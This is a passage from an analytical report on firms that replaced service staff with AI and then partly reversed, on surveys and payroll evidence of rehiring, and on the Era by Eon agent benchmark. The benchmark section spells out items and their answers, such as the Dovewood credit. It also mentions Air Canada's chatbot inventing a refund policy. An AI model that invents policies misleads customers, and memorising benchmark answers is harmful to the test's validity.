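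The fall from 11 minutes to two probably overstates how much faster the assistant was, because it may have handled mostly the easier questions. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) cites a test by the technology writer Gergely Orosz, who found that the assistant recited Klarna's documents without inventing anything, then quickly passed him to a human agent. If human agents got most of the hard questions, the assistant's average would be short even if it saved little time on any one question.

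The figure of 700 agents is also hard to interpret. If a full-time agent works 160 hours a month, 700 agents work 112,000 hours, or about three minutes for each of the 2.3 million conversations, which is much less than 11 minutes. Klarna's agents may have handled several chats at once, as Alibaba's did, or Klarna may have adjusted the figure because the assistant's chats were easy.

The fall in repeat contacts is the best evidence that the assistant solved people's problems. But it covers only the first month, and repeat contacts would also have fallen if customers gave up.

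### Klarna's headcount

Many accounts say that Klarna dismissed 700 people because of the assistant. One Polish example is *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* ("Klarna laid off 700 employees") (Chum, 2026). These accounts probably merge two events. Klarna laid off about 700 employees in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and nearly two years before Klarna announced its assistant. The 700 in the 2024 announcement was an estimate of how many people it would take to do the assistant's work. At least some of those people would not have been Klarna employees, since Fortune (2024) reported that the company outsourced customer service work.

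Klarna's March 2025 filing for its stock market listing is a more reliable record. Banking Dive reported the staff numbers, and Fintech Takes, a financial technology newsletter, reported the costs.

| Year | Full-time employees at year-end | Customer service and operations costs |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5,527 | $287 million |
| 2023 | 4,352 | $240 million |
| 2024 | 3,422 | $203 million |

Klarna's number of employees fell by 21% in 2023, before the assistant's launch, and by 21% again in 2024. Service and operations costs fell by $47 million in the year before the launch and by $37 million in the year after it. Whatever reduced costs in 2023 may have continued to do so in 2024, so the assistant may not have caused all of the later fall. But revenue grew by 24% in 2024, and without the assistant Klarna might have had to spend more on service.

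Klarna shrank mainly by not replacing people who left. In 2023 it stopped recruiting anyone except engineers. Its explanation for the smaller workforce later changed. *Klarna froze hiring because of AI* (Hogg, 2024) reports that a spokesperson said in February 2024 that AI did not directly explain the previous year's fall. By the 2025 filing, Klarna was trying to attract investors, and it attributed the reductions in both years to a strategic decision to cut headcount and use AI to become more efficient.

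Press reports give other totals, partly because they quote executives' round numbers from different dates. For example, Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025) reports that staff fell from 5,000 to 3,800. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, had given those figures a year earlier, and the company already had fewer than 3,800 staff by the end of 2024.

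### Klarna's return to human service

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost when organising customer service, and that the result was "lower quality". He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. Klarna had started recruiting freelancers, two so far, who would choose their own hours and work from anywhere in Sweden. He hoped some recruits would be enthusiastic Klarna customers. A spokesperson told Fortune that Klarna was "very much still AI-first" and, apart from hiring these freelancers, wasn't replacing people who left.

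The change had gone further by September. Fisher (2025), in *Klarna Redeploys Staff to Customer Service*, relays a Business Insider report that Klarna had moved people from marketing, engineering and legal teams into customer service. The report was based on three employees and didn't establish how many people had moved. Klarna had first told these employees that their old roles were no longer a priority, so it may have been finding work for surplus staff as well as filling a gap. That month, Siemiatkowski told Reuters that Klarna had "over indexed" on using AI to cut costs and had spent six months correcting this. The company was then advertising just over two dozen jobs in total.

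Klarna kept using the assistant. CXM (2025), a trade publication on customer experience, reported in November that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved about $60 million. That is 22% more agents than Klarna originally claimed, but its active customers also grew by about 22%, from 93 million at the end of 2024 to roughly 114 million in the third quarter of 2025. The assistant may therefore have been doing more work because Klarna had more customers, rather than because it had taken over a larger share of customer service.

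Klarna, the company most often cited for bringing people back, told investors in February 2026 that its headcount had fallen by 49% since late 2022. A 49% drop from the filing's figure of 5,527 leaves about 2,800 employees, some 600 fewer than at the end of 2024.

Headcount is inconclusive because it leaves out freelancers and outsourced agents, but spending should include them. Klarna (2026) reported customer service and operations costs of $58 million for the second quarter of 2026, up 14% from $51 million a year earlier. Revenue rose 27% over the same period, so these costs fell from about 6.2% of revenue to 5.6%. The category covers more than service staff, and some of the increase may have paid for extra people. But a company that had given up on automating its service would probably show a much larger rise.

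Klarna (2026) reported on 17 November that third-quarter revenue rose 12% to $1.009 billion and that its net loss was $65 million, $30 million smaller than a year before. These totals are weak evidence about customer service because lending, marketing and many other things also affect them.

Klarna is a better example of lasting automation than of failed automation. It began guaranteeing customers help from a person, but it still relied on AI, and its workforce kept shrinking.

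### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

The bank introduced a voice bot in 2025 to answer simple requests, so that staff could spend more time on complicated ones. At the end of July it announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs, saying the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. According to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*, the Finance Sector Union said this was the first time anyone had told it about job cuts caused by AI.

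The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The union said members had reported that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. A few weeks later the bank cancelled the cuts and apologised. In a statement to Bloomberg, quoted in Morris's *This Bank Fired Workers And Replaced Them With AI*, the bank said that it "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. The bank let the 45 employees choose between staying and leaving with the promised payments.

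In Australian employment law, a job is redundant when the employer no longer needs anyone to do it. The bank was therefore admitting that it still needed the work, but it didn't say whether the bot had performed badly or the bank had misjudged demand. Morris's report says the bank found that the AI couldn't do the job, and Fisher says the bank acknowledged that empathy can't be automated. Neither claim appears in the statement to Bloomberg.

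The two accounts of call volumes could both be true. Suppose the bot answered 2,000 calls a week that staff would otherwise have taken, while 3,000 extra calls came in for unrelated reasons. Staff would then have 1,000 more calls to answer, even though the bot had worked as the bank said. Calls would also rise if customers rang again because the bot hadn't solved their problems. To tell these situations apart, the bank would need to know how many callers had already spoken to the bot about the same problem.

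Even the bank's own figure looks too small to justify the cuts. Divided among 45 people, 2,000 calls a week is about 44 calls each, or nine a day. Each call would have to take 51 minutes of an employee's time to fill a 38-hour week. Some of the 45 may have worked part-time, and staff do other things between calls, but this calculation was reason to doubt the plan before the union complained.

One of the 45, Kathryn Sullivan, had worked for the bank for 25 years and had helped test the bot's responses. The bank used some of her knowledge to improve the bot but lost the rest, because she decided not to return when it reversed the cuts. That loss came from how the bank handled the redundancies, and it doesn't show why the bank needed the jobs.

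### Ford's veteran engineers

Ford had relied increasingly on automated systems to check the quality of its cars and was disappointed with the results. In June 2026, the company said it had "hired or promoted" 350 veteran engineers (Bussewitz, 2026).

Other accounts say that Ford dismissed and then rehired all 350. *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) says this at first but later says that only some were former employees. It also says that Ford put them back on quality work in June, whereas Bussewitz's wording suggests that Ford was announcing appointments it had already made.

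In the same week, Ford came top among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's annual study of new-car quality, for the first time in 16 years. Engineers who started in June could not have improved cars that people had already bought and rated, so if the engineers contributed to the result, many of them must have started earlier. Ford's spokesperson credited both AI and the expertise of its teams.

Of the three companies, only Ford had an executive who came close to blaming missing knowledge. Charles Poon, its vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had mistakenly expected good quality from "just introducing artificial intelligence and ingesting the design requirements that we had". Ford found that design requirements, which are codified knowledge, weren't enough. Its choice of veterans suggests that experience supplied at least part of what was missing.

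Poon's remark doesn't establish whether this knowledge was tacit or only undocumented. The software may also have applied the written requirements badly.

### Testing the explanations

Several explanations compete in each case, and more than one can be right. The table gives the main evidence for each.

| Explanation | Klarna | Commonwealth Bank | Ford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff had unwritten knowledge | Weak: it didn't focus on recruiting experienced agents | No direct evidence | Moderate: it sought veterans and found written requirements insufficient |
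| Misjudged workload | Little evidence | Strong: overtime, and the bank's admission that it needed the jobs | No evidence |
| Weak software | Some: a tester found the assistant limited | Possible | Some: the tools fell short of expectations |
| Customers wanted a person | Strong: the promise of access to a human | Possible | Doesn't apply |
| Union pressure | No evidence | Strong for the speed of the reversal | No evidence |
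| Publicity | Some: it was preparing to list its shares | Some: the cuts drew public criticism | Little evidence |

Klarna's choice of new staff is evidence against the idea that it needed its former agents' unwritten specialist knowledge. If it had lost knowledge that only its experienced agents had, it should have tried to get those agents back. Instead, it looked for freelancers, perhaps from among its customers, and moved marketers, engineers and lawyers into customer service. Most of these people would know little about handling a disputed payment, but they could recognise an annoyed customer, so Klarna may still have needed ordinary human skills in dealing with people.

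Klarna's explanation fits a badly chosen objective better than missing knowledge. Siemiatkowski said the company had given cost too much weight in its decisions, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder rushes the job because only punctuality earns a bonus. But at Klarna the managers chose the target, and the assistant didn't need to misinterpret anything for quality to fall. Klarna had also measured satisfaction and repeat contacts in the first month, and both looked good, so quality either fell later or fell in a way these measures didn't detect.

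A firm could give a better model the same documents to find out whether failures came from weak software or from knowledge missing from the documents. If the new model solves the cases that the old one failed, the software was the problem. Air Canada's chatbot is an example of weak software. It invented a refund policy, and the airline had to pay the customer $880. The real policy was already in writing, so the chatbot needed no unwritten knowledge to answer correctly.

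When Orosz tested Klarna's assistant, it did the opposite. It recited the documents accurately, then quickly transferred him to a person. This could be because the documents didn't cover his questions or because Klarna hadn't allowed the assistant to do more.

Customers may want a person even when the software can solve their problem, as the ratings of Alibaba's AI agent suggested. Siemiatkowski's promise of access to a human would make sense for that reason alone. Klarna could check whether its customers have this preference by looking at when they ask for a person. Those who ask in their first message haven't yet seen the assistant fail, although some may remember an earlier failure.

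Union pressure explains why the Commonwealth Bank reversed publicly and within weeks, but not why team leaders were answering phones. The union had an interest in saying that calls were rising, but the bank admitted that it needed the jobs, which supports the union's main point.

Publicity probably made Klarna's changes look larger than they were, both when it automated customer service and when it brought people back. In 2024, when Klarna was already discussing a possible listing with banks, its claims about AI made it look efficient. By September 2025, just before the listing, Siemiatkowski was saying that investors cared less about savings than about growth and what Klarna offered its customers. A promise of human service suited that message, and announcing it had cost very little because it involved two freelancers.

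The argument that these companies underestimated unwritten knowledge comes mostly from outsiders. Bussewitz quotes Betsy Summers of the research firm Forrester, who says companies miss the "invisible work" people do beyond their job descriptions. Bussewitz also quotes the management professor Brooks Holtom, who says companies don't spend enough time understanding how work gets done. Both points match what researchers saw at Xerox and in the law firm, but neither Summers nor Holtom offers evidence from inside Klarna or the bank. Bill Driscoll of Robert Half also says AI can't replicate institutional knowledge, among other things, but his company earns money by finding staff for employers.

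Illingworth argues that Ford, the Commonwealth Bank and IBM all made the same error of counting what the software produced and overlooking the problems that staff had prevented. This is plausible for Ford, where a missed defect might lead to a recall months later. The evidence suggests that the bank made a simpler error and miscounted the calls that staff were visibly answering. IBM says its internal assistant answers 94% of employees' personnel questions, and it plans to triple entry-level hiring in the United States. Neither fact shows that IBM cut jobs because of the assistant and then restored them.

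News reports are also a poor sample of companies that have automated service work. Lucy Beaumont of SHL, which makes employment tests, told Bussewitz that companies often keep their reversals quiet. Companies whose cuts cause no trouble are also unlikely to make the news again. Klarna's continued use of AI is easy to trace because, as a listed company, it publishes its costs every quarter.

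## Surveys and payroll data on jobs cut for AI

It is hard to know how often companies reverse the job cuts they made for AI, as Bussewitz wrote in October 2026. Several research and recruitment companies have surveyed managers or workers to find out. The reported rates range from 7% to 68%, largely because they are percentages of different groups.

### Gartner's surveys of customer service leaders

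In November, *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reported a survey of 275 customer service leaders by Gartner, a research and advisory company. Of these leaders, 21% said their organisation had cut service staff because of AI, by an average of 16.7% over the previous 18 months. If the organisations were of similar size and the other 79% cut nobody because of AI, then AI reduced service staff across the whole group by about 3.5% (0.21 × 16.7%).

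That is almost the same result as a year earlier, when Gartner (2025) surveyed 321 leaders and found that 20% had cut staff because of AI. According to Gartner's *Customer Service and Support Leaders Must Prioritize Blending Human Strengths with AI* (2025), over 80% of organisations in the earlier survey planned to have fewer service staff within 18 months. They have until spring 2027, but have so far reduced staff more slowly than they expected.

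As at Klarna, dismissals were not the usual way to reduce staff. In the later survey, 45% of leaders reported a hiring freeze, 39% were moving service staff to other parts of the business, and 20% reported forced reductions.

Gibson also reports that 7% of leaders had rehired people after earlier reductions and that 11% planned to within 18 months. Both figures are percentages of all 275 leaders, most of whom had not cut anyone because of AI. To find the rate among those who had, suppose that every organisation that rehired was one of them:

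- 21% of 275 is about 58 organisations that cut staff because of AI.
- 7% of 275 is about 19 organisations that rehired.
- 19 ÷ 58 is about 33%.

As many as a third of the organisations that cut staff for AI (19 of 58) may already have rehired someone. The true share could be lower, because the rehiring figure covers earlier staff cuts of any kind. If only ten of the 19 had made their cuts because of AI, the rate would be 17%. The sample is also so small that, even if it were random, the result would be consistent with a true rate from about 21% to 45%.

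In February 2026, Gartner (2026) forecast that by 2027 half of the companies that attributed job cuts to AI would rehire people to do similar work under different job titles. Half of the 58 organisations would be 29, about ten more than the 19 already counted. Around 30 said they planned to rehire, which would be more than enough if they had cut staff for AI and were not among the 19. Kathy Ross, a Gartner analyst, told Gibson that the new figures support the forecast. They are compatible with it, but some of the plans run into 2028, and Gibson's figures don't show how many of the organisations planning to rehire had cut staff for AI.

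The forecast is also easier to meet than it sounds, because a company that dismissed 50 people and rehired two of them would count.

### Other surveys of rehiring

Careerminds sells outplacement, which helps dismissed employees find new work. Its *AI-led layoffs* (2026) describes a survey of 600 human resources professionals, all of whom had made layoffs in the previous year. The survey ran from 12 to 14 February 2026, according to Innovative Human Capital. More than three-quarters of respondents said their organisation had laid people off because technology such as AI was replacing their roles. Of those organisations, about 33% had since refilled between a quarter and half of the roles, and about 36% had refilled more than half.

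The recruitment company Robert Half surveyed hiring managers instead. Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course* reports that Robert Half asked 1,365 of them in Canada, and that 34% of those who had cut posts after adopting AI had since restored the same or very similar posts. For the United States, Robert Half's *The AI hiring paradox* draws on more than 2,000 hiring managers and puts the share at "3 in 10 employers". This probably means 3 in 10 of the employers that had cut posts after adopting AI, since that fits the Canadian result and the vendor blog Rework gives a Robert Half figure of 29% of the companies that laid people off after adopting AI. Read literally, it would mean that 30% of all employers had cut posts for AI and then restored them, which is over four times Gartner's figure.

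SHL's online survey covered 1,029 employed adults in the United States and 1,007 in the United Kingdom, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026). The same blog's *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026) reports that 16% of the whole sample, and 19.1% of the Americans, said that AI had replaced them and that their employer had later asked them to return. The headline of Hong's *‘AI rebounding’* (2026) instead treats the American figure as a share of workers whom AI replaced. If that is correct, employers asked back about a fifth of an unknown and possibly small number of workers, rather than nearly a fifth of all employed Americans.

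| Survey | Who answered | Rate | Share of whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, late 2026 | 275 customer service leaders | 7% had rehired | All leaders surveyed |
| Careerminds, February 2026 | 600 HR professionals who had made layoffs | 68% had refilled at least a quarter of the roles | Organisations with AI-related layoffs |
| Robert Half, Canada | 1,365 hiring managers | 34% had restored posts | Managers who cut posts after adopting AI |
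| SHL, October 2026 | 2,036 workers | 16% had been asked back | All workers surveyed, on SmarterArticles' reading |

On a comparable basis, the Gartner and Robert Half surveys roughly agree. Gartner's upper limit is 33% of the organisations that cut jobs, and Robert Half's figures are 29% and 34%. Careerminds' rate is still twice as high, even though it excludes companies that refilled less than a quarter of the roles. Its respondents may have come from companies that made larger or more hurried cuts, or they may have counted ordinary recruitment as refilling a lost role.

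Surveys of companies also give a much higher rehiring rate than a count of people would. The workplace software company Visier examined records of 2.4 million employees at 142 companies and found that about 5.3% of laid-off employees returned to the same employer, according to Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025). Visier counted layoffs for any reason, and a company can refill a post without rehiring the person who held it. Still, a laid-off worker who reads that a third of companies rehired could easily expect a one in three chance of being rehired.

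Most of these sponsors have something to sell to a company that regrets its cuts. Robert Half earns money when employers hire, SHL sells tests for choosing staff, and Careerminds ends its account by recommending its own software for planning layoffs. These interests can affect which answers reach the headline, even if the answers are true. Careerminds claims in a heading that 75% of organisations found their AI redundancies cost more than they saved, but its own figures are that 31% lost money after paying to bring roles back, 42% broke even and 27% came out ahead.

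S&P Global, whose business does not depend on recruitment, reports a small negative effect. Over the past year, the percentage of businesses that had fewer employees because of AI was 5 points higher than the percentage that had more. This figure is based on the number of businesses affected, not the number of jobs, so it does not mean that employment fell by 5%.

### Reasons for restoring jobs

None of these surveys reports asking whether the missing knowledge was undocumented or tacit. Robert Half's Canadian survey came closest. Managers who had restored posts could give several reasons:

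| Reason | Share of managers |
|---|---|
| AI needed more human oversight and quality control than expected | 38% |
| Business demand rose | 38% |
| The roles involved relationships that AI couldn't replicate | 37% |
| Teams hadn't fully or consistently adopted the AI tools | 37% |
| The roles needed institutional knowledge or context | 36% |
| Productivity gains fell short | 35% |
| Risk or compliance concerns arose | 35% |
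| Remaining staff suffered burnout or strain | 33% |

The reasons managers gave for restoring posts are too close in frequency to rank. The most and least common differ by only five percentage points. If half of the 1,365 managers had cut posts, about 230 would have restored some, and each percentage would have a margin of error of about six points either way. Rising demand, one of the two most common reasons, is unrelated to what AI can do.

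The answer "institutional knowledge or context" could cover every kind of knowledge that matters here. A manager might tick it because a clerk could sense which suppliers would accept late payment, because the clerk knew an unrecorded rule about one of them, or because such a rule was in a file the software had not been given access to. Only the first is tacit knowledge, and the third is codified.

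The answers to Careerminds' survey are similarly broad. When it asked why AI-related layoffs had disappointed, 55% of respondents said the technology needed more supervision than they had expected. About 33% said they had lost critical skills and expertise, and 28% said the remaining staff couldn't fill the gap. The last answer is weak evidence that the dismissed workers had unwritten knowledge, because otherwise colleagues with access to the same documents should have been able to take over, given time. But a company that had dismissed its only qualified accountant could also give that answer.

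A simpler explanation is that many companies had no working AI replacement. The analyst J. P. Gownder says that when he asks companies whether they have a mature, tested AI application ready to fill the jobs, nine times out of ten they don't (PropertyCasualty360, 2026). Such a company would have to rehire even if every detail of the work were in a manual.

A survey could separate these causes by asking managers to pick one task that went badly after the cuts and say whether the information it required was written down, whether the software had access to that information, and whether the former employee could have explained it.

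### Payroll records of young workers

Payroll records don't depend on anyone's memory or opinion of a decision. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for companies employing over 26 million Americans. They followed the same set of companies, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using the task ratings of Eloundou and colleagues, and tracked employment in each group from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

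The paper reports no general loss of jobs. By June 2026, employment at these companies had risen by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. The two most exposed groups therefore had about 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap. The paper also reports a substantial decline in early-career employment in occupations including customer support.

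The gap has grown from 15% in July 2025 to 19%. The first version of the paper, published that August, led with 13%, but that figure isn't comparable with the 19% because it came from a different calculation that adjusted for changes affecting whole companies.

Companies opened this gap mainly by hiring fewer young people. Young workers left their jobs at a lower rate after 2022, and that rate fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. The decline in young workers' employment was also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to complete tasks rather than to learn or improve their own work. Base pay hardly changed. This is consistent with Autor and Thompson's theory if software took over expert and inexpert tasks in proportions whose effects on pay cancelled out, but pay may also be slow to adjust.

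### Objections to the payroll findings

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these as patterns, not estimates of what AI caused. Other economists have proposed different causes, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues try to test in the August 2026 revision.

One objection to blaming AI is that exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT, as Frank and colleagues found. The payroll data also show an earlier decline, because exposed occupations gained ground during the pandemic and then lost it. But by November 2022 they were roughly back where they had been in 2018 and 2019 relative to the least exposed occupations. Young workers' relative employment in them has since fallen by about another 18 percentage points, which a return to normal would not explain.

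Iscenko and Curto Millet pointed to the rise in interest rates, which began a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates leaves the gap at 18 points. This adjustment is only a limited check, because the sensitivity measure comes from the years before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries.

Studies disagree on how much remote work explains the link between AI and junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that the link weakened greatly once they accounted for working from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to the payroll data and found that AI exposure still mattered and remote work hardly did. The disagreement therefore seems to come from the data, and neither source covers the whole workforce.

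Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation makes the biggest difference, halving the gap between the most and least exposed groups from 18 points to 9. In a larger sample of companies, which starts in 2021, the same adjustment reduces the gap from 19 points to 6, and the remaining gap could be chance. It is hard to say whether the adjusted or unadjusted figures are better. If the pandemic harmed recent graduates' education, the adjustment rightly removes a separate cause. But if AI replaces what people learn at university, the adjustment removes part of the effect that the economists want to measure.

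The result is also weaker in two other comparisons. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations within the same company, using the rules of their 2025 version, the estimated decline for the most exposed group shrank from about 11% to 5% and was no longer statistically significant, though the decline for the second most exposed group held up at about 12%. The gap is also much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where it was 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll data. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where much office work takes place, and differ most on education, health and public administration. Tucker, at the US Census Bureau, found a similar pattern by age and industry in government employment records.

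### Codified knowledge and experience

The paper's suggested explanation is that AI replaces codified knowledge, which young workers bring from their education, more readily than what people learn on the job. In the 2025 version, which Wladawsky-Berger quotes, the economists described on-the-job knowledge as "the idiosyncratic tips and tricks that accumulate with experience". Many of these tips and tricks are undocumented rather than tacit, like the Xerox technicians' story about error code E053.

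To test the idea, they had a small OpenAI model use ADP's descriptions to score 7,514 job titles from 1 to 10 for codified knowledge and separately for tacit knowledge. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations with high codified scores, and older workers' employment grew faster in those with high tacit scores. After adjusting for the share of graduates, only the second pattern remains statistically significant.

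This has the same flaw as Schaal's index, because a model cannot find unwritten knowledge in a job description. The instructions listed which subjects to treat as tacit, including customer service, management and mechanical work, and which to treat as codified, including law and medicine. The scores therefore reflect a view about how people usually learn each subject.

The explanation also fits poorly with the field experiments, where AI passed on some of the experts' skill and helped newcomers most. If an AI assistant can bring a recruit up to the level of an experienced colleague in two months, a company might hire more recruits, who usually cost less. But the same assistant lets the existing team handle more customers, so the company may not need to hire for a while. Employers who want to reduce staff without dismissing anyone stop hiring, which hurts young people most, whatever kind of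 knowledge they lack, and gives fewer of them the chance to gain experience.

### Where the surveys and payroll records disagree

Surveys and payroll data both indicate that AI has not caused mass job losses and that employers have relied more on reduced hiring than on dismissals. The hiring freezes Gartner reported are a plausible explanation for the payroll figures. Robert Half also found that 35% of American hiring managers were putting more emphasis on experienced candidates over entry-level ones.

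If SHL's American figure of 19.1% is a share of all workers, it is hard to reconcile with the payroll data. About 160 million people work in the United States, so AI would have replaced some 30 million of them, and their employers would then have asked them back. Losses on that scale should have raised the rate at which people left their jobs, at least for a time, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that this rate fell after 2022 across age groups and levels of exposure to AI. Some respondents may have counted a change of duties as being replaced. The figure is more believable as a share of replaced workers, though SHL surveyed only people with jobs and so missed anyone replaced by AI who was still looking for work.

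Careerminds' results conflict with the payroll records in another way. Its respondents more often named entry-level than mid-level roles as the worst affected, and most of their organisations had refilled a large share of the roles they cut, usually within six months. If that were typical, young workers in exposed occupations should have regained some ground by June 2026, but they fell further behind. Companies may have refilled junior posts with experienced people, or the companies Careerminds reached may be unusual. The payroll data can't show which explanation is right, because ADP removes the companies' names, so the economists could not identify those that had cut jobs for AI.

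## Tests of agents on company facts that no document states

Researchers can build a company's records themselves, and decide what to leave out, to test directly whether AI fails at a job because nobody wrote down what it needed to know. Surveys and payroll records can't show this. In September, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026), in *Era by Eon*, gave twelve AI agents questions about a fictional company. The answers depended on facts that neither the questions nor the company's documents stated, although an agent could work them out from other records.

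### The service credit

The fictional company sells financial technology to other businesses. A program generated its 250 customers, 3,000 support tickets, 3,506 recorded calls and 2,367 documents, and made them available through simulated versions of software that companies use. Contracts are in Salesforce, a database of customers and sales. Support tickets are in Zendesk, and call transcripts are in Gong. The agents could read all of this but not change it, and they had no colleague to ask.

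One question concerns a service credit, a discount the company owes a customer when its service falls short. The agent must say what percentage the company owes a customer called Dovewood Analytics, from which month, and for how many months. The evidence is in three places:

1. In Salesforce, Dovewood's only contract runs from 19 September 2023 to 19 September 2024 and shows a credit of 0%.
2. In Gong, at the end of a call on 22 August 2024, the salesperson Ana Dalewick promises five percentage points for every month of the contract in which Dovewood opened an urgent ticket. The credit is capped at 15% and starts from the first such month. She says the promise is "not in the contract paperwork yet".
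3. In Zendesk, Dovewood has eleven tickets. Four are urgent, and they date from December, March, May and September.

Four months at five points each would make 20%, but the credit is capped at 15%. It runs for ten months, from December 2023 to the end of the contract in September 2024. The agent must get all three values right. An agent that relies on the contract will answer 0%.

The program created this question by finding a customer with urgent tickets in at least two months, inventing a promise and adding Dalewick's remark to the end of an existing transcript. It then recalculated the answer from the records that agents would see, and would have dropped the question if the two answers had differed. The program used no language model, so the answer can't contain a model's mistake.

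Dalewick would not need to search for the promise, and an agent that suspects it exists can find it easily. None of Dovewood's 23 calls mentioned a credit before the program added the remark, so searching those transcripts for the word "credit" would lead straight to it. It is harder for the agent to doubt a contract that looks complete.

A careful employee might still dispute the official answer, because a salesperson's spoken promise doesn't always bind her company. A finance team would probably check with her manager before paying, but the test treats the promise as binding and counts a refusal to answer as a mistake.

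### Stated and hidden facts

Gruenbaum and colleagues also gave the models 27 questions with every rule stated in the question itself or in a company document. One was what percentage of customers in each size class had an urgent ticket still open. The team ran each of six models in two agent programs, only one of which let the model write and run code.

| Model | Stated facts, with code (of 27) | Hidden facts, with code (of 24) | Hidden facts, without code (of 24) |
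|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24 | 12 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores for hidden facts come from eight questions, which the models attempted three times each. The models attempted each question with stated facts only once.

With code, the four strongest models answered 22 to 25 of the 27 stated questions, which is too close to rank them. Their scores differed much more when the facts were hidden. Claude Sonnet 5 matched Claude Fable 5.1 when the rules were stated, but when they were hidden, it got only 6 of 24 attempts right, against 15 for Fable.

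Running code raised GPT-6 Astra's score on stated facts from 8 to 24 but made almost no difference on hidden facts. A script can count urgent tickets across 3,000 records in seconds, but it will search a transcript for a promise only if the model programs it to.

The comparison does not establish the cause with certainty, because the two sets contain different questions. The hidden-fact questions may also have been harder in other ways, such as requiring the agent to combine information from more systems. A better test would give the same agents the same eight questions with the missing rule written in a document. Gruenbaum and colleagues propose such a test, using a written store of the facts employees know, but have not yet run it.

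### Where agents looked and where they stopped

Each of the eight questions received 36 attempts, three from each agent.

| What the agent had to find | Evidence for the hidden fact | Correct attempts (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Which contact had left a customer, and when | Remark on a call | 21 |
| Why a customer dropped an extra purchase | Remark on a call | 13 |
| Which planned software feature a lost deal was waiting for | Remark on a call | 10 |
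| The service credit | Remark on a call | 10 |
| How much a salesperson's open deals should bring in today | Old report that gave results but not the method | 12 |
| Which of two recorded amounts for a deal was official | Field naming the official system | 7 |
| Which renewal offer a customer signed | Last day on which each offer's price was valid | 1 |
| Which engineer had the most open tasks on the current plan | Date on which the old plan stopped changing | 0 |

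Agents did best when somebody had stated the hidden rule aloud. They got 54 of 144 attempts right on the four questions about calls, and Fable without code got all twelve of its attempts right. The easiest question also gave a hint by asking which of the contacts "who used to be on the calls" had left.

The question about the old report comes closest to testing whether an agent can learn a skill from examples. The report listed a salesperson's deals with an amount for each, and the agent had to infer how the amounts were calculated and apply the same method to current records. Fable and Astra did this correctly in all twelve of their attempts, and the other four models never did.

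Agents answered the last two questions in the table correctly only once in 72 attempts. The four agents that used Fable or Astra also searched least on these two, averaging 7 to 17 tool calls, compared with 17 to 109 on the other six. None of the four declined to answer either question, although Astra declined other questions five times in each program. Gruenbaum and colleagues say this is consistent with an agent finding a plausible value and stopping.

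Agents knew from the question about two recorded amounts that the records conflicted, and Fable found the official amount in all six attempts. But the question about engineers' tasks didn't mention an old plan and a new one. An agent that found the old plan would have had no obvious reason to keep looking, just as the refund agent has no reason to doubt the courier's delivery date.

The result for renewal offers is strangely low, because an agent that found three offers and picked one at random would be right about 12 times in 36. Something may have drawn the agents to the wrong offer, or they may have read the wrong documents. The question may also be unfair, because a real salesperson can agree to honour an expired price. The saved results don't include the agents' answers, so nobody can use them to check which explanation is right.

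### Limits of the Era study

All these results come from eight questions about one generated company, so they are a weak guide to how often agents would fail at a real company. Gruenbaum and colleagues estimate that the best agent's true success rate is between 55% and 88%. They treat its 24 attempts as independent, but the agent was right every time on six questions and wrong every time on the other two. If each question counts once, the agent has six successes out of eight, and the same method gives a range of about 41% to 93%.

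The clues are also artificial. Each remark comes at the end of a call that doesn't lead up to it, and its wording is the same in every generated company. The researchers haven't tested how well a person would do with the same records, which matters most for the two questions that nearly every agent failed.

Eon, the researchers' employer, has a commercial interest in the results. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a follow-up paper, calls the system that generates the companies a product. Tests that strong agents still fail help show why someone would need that system.

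An earlier paper, *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026), offers some evidence that the generated data is realistic. A program that looks for signs of artificial data flagged 55.2% of records at first and none after revisions. But the researchers used that program to guide the revisions, so the final result is less convincing than the same result from a new test would be.

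The study tests only part of what an experienced employee knows. An agent can recover every answer from the records, and a colleague could state each missing fact in a sentence. The test therefore concerns undocumented knowledge, though some of it is only loosely undocumented, since a transcript of Dalewick's promise exists. If she had made the promise in an unrecorded conversation over lunch, an agent could not find it by searching. The test also doesn't cover judgments such as recognizing from four lines of text that a customer is embarrassed.

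### Tasks from real workplace sessions

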